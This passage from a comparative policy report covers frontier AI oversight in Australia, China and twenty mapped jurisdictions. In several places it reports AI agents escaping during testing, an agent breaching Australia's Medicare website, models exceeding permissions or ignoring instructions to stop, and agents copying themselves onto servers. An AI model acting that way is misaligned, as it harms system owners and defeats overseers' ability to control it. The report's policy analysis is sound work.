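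The incident seems to have changed the content. Officials reviewed the breach and made 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting, with deadlines, when AI agents misbehave or carry out cyberattacks. A parliamentary committee that had existed since August wrote to Albanese on 12 October, citing the breach as evidence that stronger safeguards were needed. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies.

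The government announced its plan on 10 November. "Strong mandatory safety and security protections will be legislated", the ministers' joint statement said, for all frontier AI companies that "wish to operate in Australia". A "new targeted regulator" would enforce them with significant penalties. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
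- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- adapt when standards change.

The regulator would cover only frontier companies, so Charlton's argument against a single regulator for the whole economy still partly applies. The safety institute would supply the regulator with technical expertise and, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, carry out the independent assessments. British MPs proposed much the same division of labour in the same month.

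### What Australia has actually enacted

Almost none of this is law. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | Exists, with no power to compel developers |
| Voluntary AI Safety Standard | Exists, not binding |
| Regulator and six duties for frontier companies | Announced on 10 November; no bill yet |
| Criminal penalties for AI companies | The government has agreed to consider them |
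| Evaluators inside AI companies | Recommended by the parliamentary committee |

The government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that ministers haven't yet said what counts as a frontier company or a notifiable incident, what "rapidly" means, or how large the penalties will be. If the definition covered only models already released, the law would not cover the prototype that got into the Medicare site.

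The criminal proposals are the most unusual. Under one, a company would commit an offence if its model did harm that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. It isn't clear that the Medicare breach broke any Australian law. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

The committee's final report, with 46 recommendations, was out by 2 December. It recommends giving evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, as Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains. It also recommends barring regulators from using a company's own incident reports to penalise it, although they could still investigate independently. This concession to developers is probably sensible, because the Medicare case suggests that late reporting is a bigger problem than lenient punishment, and a government can't fix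 a flaw it doesn't know about.

It is less clear who would do the evaluating. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The safety institute's reported budget of A$29.9 million would be tight if every frontier developer needed an on-site evaluator.

### Can a law keep up with the technology?

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and EU legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. Enforcement of those rules started more than five years after the proposal. Critics of regulation can fairly ask how useful a law drafted today will be in 2031.

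Keeping details out of the statute makes a law easier to update. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, Korea sets its own by decree, and Australia wants companies to follow standards as they change. This helps when numbers go out of date, but not much when the law's basic assumptions turn out to be wrong. EU legislators assumed that danger begins when a model reaches the market, but the agents that escaped during testing in 2026 showed that it can begin earlier. Correcting that assumption would probably take another amendment, although the Omnibus suggests that the EU can pass one when it wants to.

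### Can it reach a developer abroad?

The other common objection is that most frontier developers are in the United States or China, where regulators in Brussels or Canberra can't reach them. In May 2026 the Commission was still relying on developers to offer access voluntarily. OpenAI had offered access to one of its cyber models, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced nothing definite, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

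Supporters of regulation reply that companies want customers. The EU can fine a foreign developer or shut it out of one of the world's richest markets, and OpenAI and Anthropic answered the AI Office's first questions. Australia is trying the same approach with a smaller market. *From Principles to Power Points* (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) interprets Albanese's July speech as a clear signal that companies will have to meet conditions to sell there. Australia can also offer land and renewable energy for data centres, and OpenAI is already involved in building a very large one outside Sydney.

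This gives governments real influence over companies that do business with them, but an AI agent can break into a country's websites even if its developer has no customers there. OpenAI sells its products in Australia and has a lot to lose. A developer with no Australian business could have caused the same breach, and a law for companies that "wish to operate in Australia" would give the regulator very little power over that developer.

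The threat of a ban is also weaker once hospitals and banks rely on a model, because the ban would harm the government's own citizens. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* adds that Washington can use export rules to cut off a model that Australian systems depend on, and that Australia would have little recourse. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first, so no foreign regulator could have threatened to take away the model's customers.

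The Australian committee has suggested getting round part of the problem by letting companies that train their models overseas meet the evaluation requirement through the network of institutes. A test in London might then satisfy a regulator in Canberra. The British and Australian institutes agreed in May to share what they learn about frontier models and to consider exchanging staff, according to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Australia would save money by relying on overseas tests but, like Japan, would depend on Britain's access to American models.

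Market access probably works best as leverage for duties that developers can easily meet. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting, and it seems very unlikely that a developer would leave Europe or Australia to avoid it. A requirement to hand over an unreleased model against the US government's wishes would be much harder to enforce, and neither Europe nor Australia has yet tried to impose one.

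## How does China organise oversight?

A Chinese company must satisfy officials before it offers a chatbot to the public, whereas a developer in the EU can release a model without approval and deal with the regulator afterwards. China has no general AI law, so officials rely on a set of administrative rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that also censors online speech, leads most of this work.

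### A rule for each kind of service

Ministries can issue such rules without a legislative vote, and they tend to write new ones when a new kind of service becomes popular. A single chatbot can fall under several of them.

| Measure | In effect since | What it asks of a chatbot's provider | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register the algorithm | Yes |
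| Provisions on synthetic media | January 2023 | Manage AI-made text, images and voices | Yes |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Assess security before launch and keep out prohibited content | Yes |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Label AI-generated content | Yes |
| National standard GB/T 45654 | November 2025 | Meet basic safety requirements | Recommended |
| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Follow principles and minimum safety requirements for agents | Policy document |
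| Interim Measures on human-like services | July 2026 | Meet extra duties if the chatbot imitates a person | Yes |

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is formally only a recommended standard. But a company that ignored it would probably struggle to convince officials that its chatbot was safe. The opinions on agents propose sorting agents by type and level of risk, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*.

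Ordinary users notice the labelling rule most. Companies that generate AI content and platforms that carry it share responsibility for labelling it. People's Daily's *China takes comprehensive measures to curb AI misuse* describes the kind of abuse officials had in mind. Each day, one account used AI to produce between 4,000 and 7,000 false news items and made more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The rule hasn't solved the problem. A news platform's head of content safety said that AI images can still go unflagged for hours.

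### One chatbot's route to the public

China's 2023 Interim Measures exempt research and internal tools. If a company in Hangzhou built a companion chatbot for lonely people, the measures wouldn't apply while only the company's own engineers used it.

Before the launch, the company has to assess the chatbot's security. The Measures require this of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot. The company tests the chatbot's answers and submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which passes them to Beijing. The company also has to register its algorithm. If officials aren't satisfied, it can't release the chatbot to the public.

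Because this chatbot imitates a friend, the July 2026 rules also apply. The CAC's draft of December 2025 proposed that providers tell users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and bring in a human when someone talks about suicide. Even before the final rules took effect on 15 July, they led two of China's largest technology companies to start withdrawing features, the South China Morning Post reported that month in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*.

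If the chatbot later gives a user prohibited content, the company must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. Officials can inspect the company and ask where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. They can then issue a warning and set a deadline for corrections. If the company refuses, or the violation is serious, they can suspend the service. The CAC is most likely to act, though the police and the industry ministry can also do so within their own fields.

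The CAC can also have a foreign chatbot blocked. China has not approved any American models, as MacCarthy notes, but Chinese researchers use them through overseas proxies, and officials have tended to tolerate this. By July 2026 officials had become less tolerant and were telling users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that could allow American surveillance.

China has stronger control over chatbots than the EU or California does, because officials can act before the public sees the product. Its control is weaker over models still in the laboratory. The research exemption would probably cover tests like those from which agents escaped in 2026, which leaves a gap much like the one in the EU's AI Act. Other Chinese laws, such as those on cybersecurity, could still apply if an agent broke into someone's network.

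### What do Chinese officials mean by safety?

The national standard grew out of a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024. The document listed 31 risks. The first group covered violations of "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, and the others included discrimination and infringement of people's rights. A provider had to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from its test bank, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers had to be acceptable.

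The Chinese test mainly covers what a chatbot says, whereas UK AISI's cyber ranges test what a model can do. A model could pass the Chinese test by declining to discuss forbidden subjects and still be able to take over a company's network. Another could fail for accurately describing the 1989 Tiananmen protests, even though a British tester would consider that answer harmless. A pass in one country is therefore very weak evidence of how a model would do in the other.

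Chinese officials also worry about severe risks. TC260 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a much broader document that it has revised every year since 2024. The 2025 version warned that terrorists could use AI to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to People's Daily's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. It also added a principle on preventing loss of control. The current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), says in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate. It warns that this could outrun people's ability to predict and control it.

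The framework's list of risks extends well beyond what UK AISI tests. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, points to threats to the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. It also notes that the framework counts supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls as a safety risk. Such cuts may be a real problem for a Chinese company, but they are a matter of trade and industrial policy. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree that AI must be "safe" and mean quite different things.

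The CAC guided the drafting of version 3.0, and its data and technology centre took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework isn't binding, but regulators can measure companies against it, as Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Chinese companies have good reason to take that seriously, because the same regulators can suspend their services.

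### Can one scorecard compare China with other countries?

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), published in November 2026, tries to compare countries' readiness for frontier AI risks. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, led the work for the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. The writing group comes from Chinese institutions and the conference itself. Contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, along with foreign groups such as the French non-profit SaferAI. The report says it doesn't represent any government's position, but it isn't an outside audit of China.

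The report assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to the end of August. Only five countries reached the top two grades for controlling how companies deploy AI, and only six did for reporting incidents. The report gives no overall score or ranking.

Its method shows how hard the comparison is. A country gets credit if it requires developers to obtain approval or register before they deploy a high-risk or frontier system, and if it arranges for safety assessments before release. The criteria don't cover what the assessors look for, so a review of political content would apparently count the same as a test of whether a system helps with biological weapons. The indicators help establish whether a country has a procedure, but not whether two countries' procedures address the same danger.

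### China's counterpart to a safety institute

Around the Paris summit of February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which it presents abroad as its counterpart to foreign institutes. In Chinese it is called a "research network", which is more accurate because it links existing organisations.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, is a confirmed member of CnAISDA. *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025) reports that CAICT presented a set of safety commitments for Chinese companies at a meeting CnAISDA hosted in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute for the electronics industry joined the presentation. Their institutions are therefore likely members too, but the announcement confirms only CAICT's membership.

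The commitments built on a version that an industry alliance had published in December 2024, adding promises on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. CAICT said it would encourage companies to keep these promises through disclosure and testing. These voluntary commitments were the network's clearest output.

CnAISDA has no known legal powers, and there is no public evidence that it has tested a frontier model for severe risks. Officials including Shanghai's executive vice-mayor spoke at its meeting, which shows that it has political support. But it has no known mandate or budget for evaluating models, so it doesn't count as a working safety institute. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international body, which has since become WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for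 AI safety governance. That would make sense if CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad.

Other Chinese organisations do the testing that one might expect from CnAISDA. Beijing-AISI, which is separate from CnAISDA, has a set of tests called ForesightSafety Bench. The November report cites it for the finding that some models exceed their permissions or ignore a human's instruction to stop. Concordia AI, a research and consulting group, monitored 47 frontier models from around the world in 2026. It found that they could discover software vulnerabilities on their own, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia have also published a framework for managing frontier risks.

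This is serious work on the same dangers that concern UK AISI. But neither source says whether the testers saw any model before its release, or whether the CAC uses their findings when it decides if a service can launch. If the CAC doesn't use them, China has no reliable connection between the people who look for severe risks and the authority that can stop a product.

Chinese officials have been fairly frank about the gaps. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. In the same report, a researcher described a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) adds that testing is getting harder as the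 technology develops.

### The October guidelines

On 9 October 2026 the Communist Party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. They want AI to remain "safe, reliable and controllable", Reuters reported in *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026). An emergency system would be a useful addition, because a pre-launch review can't help much once a model is causing damage across several industries.

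AI safety is a small part of the document, however. Its 19 measures are mostly about industrial policy, including more computing power, wider use of AI in factories and fewer speculative investments. The most specific threat Reuters reports is against officials who cause major losses through "blind investment", and it reports no similar penalty for releasing a dangerous model.

The guidelines set a direction and leave the details to government agencies. VOA says China has not yet specified which agencies will run the monitoring and emergency systems. Until it does, developers have no new duty that they could breach. But instructions from this level of the Party tend to lead to rules, so the guidelines probably matter more than a strategy paper would in a country where ministers change every few years.

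### Will the best Chinese models have to stay closed?

Chinese companies typically publish their models' weights. In July 2026, MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. He thought Chinese leaders feared that the United States could use such models to attack Chinese networks.

This would be a major change, but the claim is unconfirmed. MacCarthy named no law, draft or official, and no second source has turned up. Three days after his article, the Chinese government published an action plan for international AI cooperation that included sharing open-source technology, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry digest. The plan makes a broad ban on open release look unlikely, but it doesn't refute MacCarthy, because a government could promote open models in general and still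 hold back a few dangerous ones.

There is better evidence that Chinese experts want some limits. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) analysis of the 2025 framework found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that developers release open models in phases, depending on their capabilities and the risk of misuse, and keep records of who redistributes them. These are proposals from experts, though, and a phased release can still end with the weights being public.

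MacCarthy also argues that China could easily adapt its existing review of chatbots to restrict dangerous models. That is plausible for a service that a Chinese company runs in China. Restricting published weights would be harder, because the current rules cover services for the public in mainland China, and a person abroad who downloads a model isn't using such a service. The CAC would have to decide before publication and would need testers who could recognise a dangerous capability. Even if a leading model stays closed, that won't prove that officials ordered it, since the company may want to charge for access.

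### Quick control, and what it controls

Supporters of central control argue that it lets China act fast, and this seems true for consumer products. According to Wen, agents became widespread around the end of 2025. The government had published its policy on them by May 2026, and TC260 had added a separate appendix on them by September. By comparison, the EU's rules on general-purpose models took more than five years to reach enforcement. Beijing can also apply a requirement nationwide at once, while American developers have to follow different laws in different states.

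Some of this speed is less impressive than it looks, because the agent policy and the framework are guidance and the October guidelines leave enforcement for later. Publishing a document is much quicker than training people who can test a frontier model. The binding rules China has put into practice deal mainly with content and services for the public.

Critics say that content control takes attention away from severe risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that work on AI safety is "much newer" in China than in the United States and that "the ecosystem is less mature", as VOA reports. He also said that incidents in China may go unreported. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 Chinese model releases between 2021 and September 2026 and found that developers had published safety results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models.

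The SemiAnalysis figure is evidence of secrecy, or perhaps indifference, but it doesn't prove that companies skipped the tests, since they may have run some privately. It also covers several years when few Chinese models were near the frontier, and VOA gives no equivalent figure for American developers.

None of this shows that censorship is the cause. Chinese work on severe risks could be less mature because the field started later there, or because Chinese models have usually been some months behind the best American ones. But companies have a clear incentive to put content controls first. A company can lose permission to operate a chatbot that produces unacceptable content about the Party, while no published rule requires it to show that its model can't help someone build a biological weapon.

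If the CAC added serious tests for cyber and biological risks to its review process, it could start enforcing them sooner than a government that still had to pass a law. It would need different staff, because people who are good at judging a model's answers to political questions won't necessarily know how to run a cyber range.

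## What do countries without an institute do instead?

Most countries without an institute leave AI to existing regulators, wait for a bill to pass, or rely on another government's regulator. Hardly any have made someone responsible for examining frontier models. The best evidence is an August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues, which maps the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions.

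### Who is in the sample

The sample is the EU and nineteen others. Seven of the nineteen have a working safety institute: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The other twelve are Brazil, Chile, Germany, India, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Germany has decided to build an institute, and India has one that may or may not test advanced models.

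Schwab and colleagues count more broadly and find evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, because they include the EU AI Office and institutes in Germany, India and Switzerland. The Swiss entry is puzzling because they found no Swiss provision on evaluating general-purpose AI.

The research team chose the twenty jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages its members could read. The percentages below therefore describe these twenty and might differ for another set.

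### What the researchers looked for

They searched each jurisdiction for rules in four areas, which follow a model from development to the aftermath of an accident:

1. Systemic risk assessment. Does anyone have to look for risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause a disaster?
2. Evaluation and verification. Does anyone have to measure what a model does, or check claims about it?
3. Prohibitions and monitoring. Which uses or abilities are forbidden, and who would notice a breach?
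4. Serious incident reporting. Who has to tell whom after an event such as a death, a major infrastructure failure or a serious violation of human rights?

The researchers read laws, decrees, guidance and strategies in full, using the same search terms everywhere. If they found nothing in one of the areas, they sent their report on that jurisdiction to an outside expert. If the expert couldn't point to anything missing, the researchers recorded a "confirmed absence". They labelled searches they couldn't complete "coverage uncertain". Readers can therefore tell a country that has no rule from one that nobody checked, which they can't do with most AI policy trackers.

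The final dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. It stops at 30 July 2026, so it excludes Australia's plan for a regulator and everything else governments decided in the autumn.

### Plenty of rules, few of them binding

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The rest are in guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85 binding provisions, and half of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

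Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six are binding. Ninety involve self-assessment, and only thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party. Most provisions name a kind of test without setting a pass mark, so a developer could run the test, get an alarming result and still comply.

According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding provision that reaches them. South Korea is best treated as a partial exception, since its ministry isn't yet enforcing the law. It also has a safety institute, so the abstract's claim holds for the countries without one.

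The mapping also covers 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. About four in five existed before they took on that role, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. The typical overseer is a ministry or financial supervisor that has added AI to its existing work. It knows the banks or broadcasters it supervises, but has no relationship with an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

Provisions for incident reporting are even more limited. The researchers found 27, of which only three set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Eight jurisdictions have none: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the UAE. Canada does have a safety institute, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone will report accidents to it.

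### How far to trust the mapping

The researchers recorded what the rules say but had little evidence of how anyone applies them. This probably makes some countries' oversight look weaker than it is. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", whatever its legal status. Similarly, a bank that ignores guidance from the UAE's central bank risks its licence.

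The data exclude defence and national security, on the grounds that many rules in those areas are secret and nobody outside government can tell a secret rule from a missing one. The exclusion is sensible, but it could hide some government testing. Frontier testing is close to intelligence work in Britain and the United States, and a signals agency in Israel or Taiwan could be examining models without appearing in the data.

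The team also used Anthropic's Claude Opus to help extract 471 of the 587 records, 98 of them from translated text, and a researcher then checked each one against the original. This check is better at catching clauses the model misread than clauses it missed, so the confirmed absences are less reliable than the rest of the dataset. The outside experts reduce the risk of missed clauses, which is probably highest for Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, the languages the team couldn't read well.

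The four areas come largely from the EU's way of thinking about AI, which helps the EU score well. The mapping also excludes laws that don't single out this kind of AI, so a country with no entry may still have laws on negligence, hacking or data breaches that apply to an AI company.

### Nine countries compared

The rows for Taiwan, Chile, Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and the UAE describe the situation in July 2026, and the other rows are more recent. In the fourth column, "no duty" means that Schwab and colleagues found no rule on reporting incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

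| Country | Main substitute | Who would examine a frontier model? | After a serious incident | How far the plan has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Sector regulators | Nobody with that task | No duty | Bill due for consultation by the end of 2026 |
| Taiwan | Sector authorities with a shared risk framework | No confirmed tester | No duty | Framework issued in July 2026, not binding |
| Brazil | A bill | The developer, if the bill passes | A duty in the courts only | In committee, 5 November 2026 |
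| Chile | A bill | The developer or the company using the model, if the bill passes | No duty | Stalled |
| Nigeria | A bill | Accredited auditors, if the bill passes | No duty | Not yet law |
| Kenya | A strategy, with a bill to follow | Accredited auditors, if the bill passes | Reporting channel promised | Bill in committee |
| South Africa | Nothing specific | Nobody with that task | No duty | Draft policy withdrawn in April 2026 |
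| UAE | Central direction with sector rules | Possibly a new federal authority | No duty | Authority established in June 2026 |
| Netherlands | The EU | The EU AI Office | The developer reports to the AI Office | In force |

### Switzerland and Taiwan leave it to each sector

Switzerland has no overarching AI law. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to draft a bill that would put the Council of Europe's AI convention into Swiss law, with a public consultation due by the end of 2026, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. Ministers have been wary of going much further. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said international governance of AI is good as long as it is "minimal", Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026).

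Switzerland's economy-wide AI rules will cover only matters central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Fields such as healthcare and transport will continue to get their own rules, Swissinfo reported when the government announced the approach. A Swiss health regulator could therefore examine an AI tool that reads X-rays, but it would have no reason to check whether the underlying model could also write malware.

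The bill is unlikely to change that. Schwab and colleagues point out that the convention covers AI systems in general and doesn't address what the most capable models can do. A Swiss law could therefore implement it faithfully without mentioning frontier models.

The work is also at an early stage. When the Federal Council took note of interim results on 28 October, it was still preparing the binding measures, which it wants to supplement with guidelines and voluntary commitments, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). The voluntary part is further along, as the Federal Office of Communications already offers organisations sample texts, at three levels of detail, for writing their own commitments.

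An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings for Schwab and colleagues attributed Switzerland's lack of domestic rules to its reliance on the reach of the EU's AI Act. Swiss users benefit from the Act if developers comply by making the model itself safer, but if developers mostly write extra documents for EU regulators, Switzerland gets neither a safer model nor the documents.

The literature that Schwab and colleagues review is divided on whether AI companies will apply EU safety measures in other markets. Christoph argues that companies can easily comply with each market's rules separately, because they can sell one model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Iradukunda disagrees, arguing that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. Iradukunda's argument seems stronger for severe risks,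 since a developer that has trained a model to refuse requests for help with weapons has little reason to undo that training for Swiss users. Swiss officials would still have no right to see the developer's safety evidence.

Swiss politicians have begun to notice the gap, at least internationally. Geneva will host the next AI summit in June 2027. On 13 November the government rejected a motion by Linda de Ventura and 14 other members of parliament to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on severe risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government shared some of their concerns. Six days later it said it was willing to accept other motions calling for minimum standards on extreme risks and an international network for independent evaluation. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that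 the government gave no reasons and that the National Council, the lower house, still has to vote. If the motions pass, Switzerland will promote independent evaluation internationally without having assigned anyone at home to do it.

Taiwan also relies on existing authorities but gives them a common framework. In July 2026 its Ministry of Digital Affairs issued an AI Risk Classification Framework for each sector's authority to use in classifying AI risks across fifteen domains. Unusually for a document of this kind, it covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But it isn't binding, and authorities can classify risks without access to a model. Schwab and colleagues list an evaluation provision for Taiwan in their summary table but say in their text that there is none.

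Taiwan's binding rules are in two laws that each cover a single sector. These laws mostly forbid harmful uses, and the police and sector authorities watch for breaches.

### What an old regulator does well

A good argument for the sector approach is that existing regulators can influence companies without a new statute. Five sets of financial guidance in the mapping contain 15 of the 55 recommendations backed by a regulator with enforcement powers, though none of the five is a statute. Banks take this guidance seriously because the regulator that issues it already inspects them. In Chile, according to an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues, the consumer agency issued only a recommendation on transparency and met resistance from industry. Even so, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now tell customers that they are AI.

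Existing regulators usually keep the reporting rules they had before AI, which can leave AI incidents unreported. Banks report suspicious transactions, hospitals report data breaches, and telecoms companies report outages. An AI agent could copy itself onto a company's servers without causing any of these, and nobody would have to report it. Israel has partly addressed this through its anti-money-laundering authority, which tells banks to file a report when they suspect that someone has used generative AI or a deepfake. This makes AI cases visible within the existing system. It works for fraud, but there is no obvious equivalent for a model that helps a customer design a pathogen.

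### Brazil, Chile and Nigeria are waiting for bills

Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, would require developers to assess systemic risks, have their models evaluated and report serious incidents. The Senate has approved it. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received it in March 2025 and appointed a deputy that May to write the committee's opinion. By 5 November 2026 he had not filed it, and no vote was scheduled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

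The delay seems to be political. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote, saying that deputies were still working on the text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Any change the Chamber makes sends the bill back to the Senate, so he had a practical reason to seek a deal first.

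Even with a quick agreement, most of the law wouldn't start until 730 days after publication, The Rio Times notes. If the government published it on 1 January 2027, most duties would begin on 31 December 2028. Some details would come even later, since the bill leaves it to sector authorities to set the deadline for reporting incidents, and they haven't set one.

Brazil has binding rules and enforcement powers in the meantime, but none of them lets anyone examine a frontier model. Its 18 provisions in force, more than any other jurisdiction in the mapping except the EU, are about crime, elections and the courts. Its data protection agency, the ANPD, can also fine social networks and has fined TikTok for failing to protect minors, according to Veja's *Câmara aprova regulação econômica das big techs*.

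The Chamber can move faster than it has on the AI bill. On 3 December it passed a bill on competition among large technology companies, which the government had proposed in September 2025. The AI bill had already been waiting for six months by then.

Chile's prospects are worse. In May 2024 its government proposed a bill that would require developers and companies that use their models to evaluate those models. According to an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues, the government's later text closely followed the EU's AI Act, and universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported the bill, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form. The bill also lacks an equivalent of the EU's incident reporting, so supporters would have had to add that later even if it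 had passed.

Nigeria's draft law, the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill of 2025, is less finished than its counterparts and broader, covering much more than AI. Under the bill, a regulator would accredit private auditors to check AI systems, and a minister would publish an annual report on compliance. Accrediting auditors is cheaper than hiring testers, which makes it attractive to a government with little money. But the auditors would still need developers to give them access, and very few people anywhere can do this kind of work. The mapping found no Nigerian ban on dangerous uses and no duty to report incidents, either in force or proposed.

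### Kenya has a strategy, and South Africa has withdrawn one

Kenya has no confirmed institute, but it has a national AI strategy from 2025, a code of practice and, since February 2026, an AI bill in the Senate. On paper, Kenya covers all four areas that Schwab and colleagues mapped, but none of these measures is binding.

Kenya's bill would create an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with enforcement powers. The mapping includes 31 bodies that governments have created or proposed specifically for AI, and only four have or would have such powers: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the UAE, and the proposed Kenyan office. Like Nigeria, Kenya would have a regulator accredit outside auditors. Its strategy also commits the government to creating a dedicated channel for reporting incidents, but none existed as of July.

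South Africa is further behind, as the only one of the twenty jurisdictions where the researchers found nothing in any of the four areas. The government withdrew its Draft National AI Policy in April 2026, though a new draft may have appeared since July. Courts and regulators can still apply general law to AI, but nobody in South Africa has the task of examining frontier models, and there is no bill that would change this.

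### The United Arab Emirates directs from the centre

The UAE has 32 provisions, twice as many as South Korea, but only two are binding. Both are in the data protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own laws. They restrict the commercial use of autonomous systems that handle personal data. A separate scheme lets accredited bodies certify that a system meets the conditions.

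Most of the Emirati material consists of principles from federal ministries and guidance from sector supervisors. Under the federal AI ethics principles of 2022, for example, AI should not be able to hurt or deceive people autonomously. The mapping includes 24 prohibitions that target what AI can do, as opposed to what people do with it, and ten of them are Emirati. These ten address the dangers that worry safety researchers most, but a company that ignored them would face no penalty.

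The central bank's February 2026 guidance is more effective. It calls for banks to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cyber security every year. If a Dubai bank built a service on a frontier model, those reviewers might be the only people in the country with a reason to look closely at the model's developer. They would be checking whether the supplier is safe for the bank, which is a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous.

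In June 2026 the UAE established a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which has enforcement powers, according to Schwab and colleagues. The government can create such a body without a long fight in parliament, so it could also quickly tell the authority to start testing models. By the end of July there was no sign that it had, and the UAE did not require anyone to report AI incidents.

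### The Netherlands relies on Brussels

France and Germany, which are both in the sample, have not written binding duties of their own for developers of general-purpose models. Their binding rules come from the EU, whose AI Act applies directly in every member state. The same is true for the Netherlands, which isn't in the sample.

The AI Office is by far the strongest substitute in the table, because its powers over developers cover the Netherlands too. A recent amendment also requires some providers of systems built on general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without going through national authorities first.

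Relying on the EU's AI Office gives the Netherlands less control. If Dutch ministers are worried about a particular model, they can ask the Office to look at it, but the Office decides what to investigate first. A separate Dutch team wouldn't necessarily get better access, but it could at least advise ministers when the Office is busy.

### One accident in Brazil and in the Netherlands

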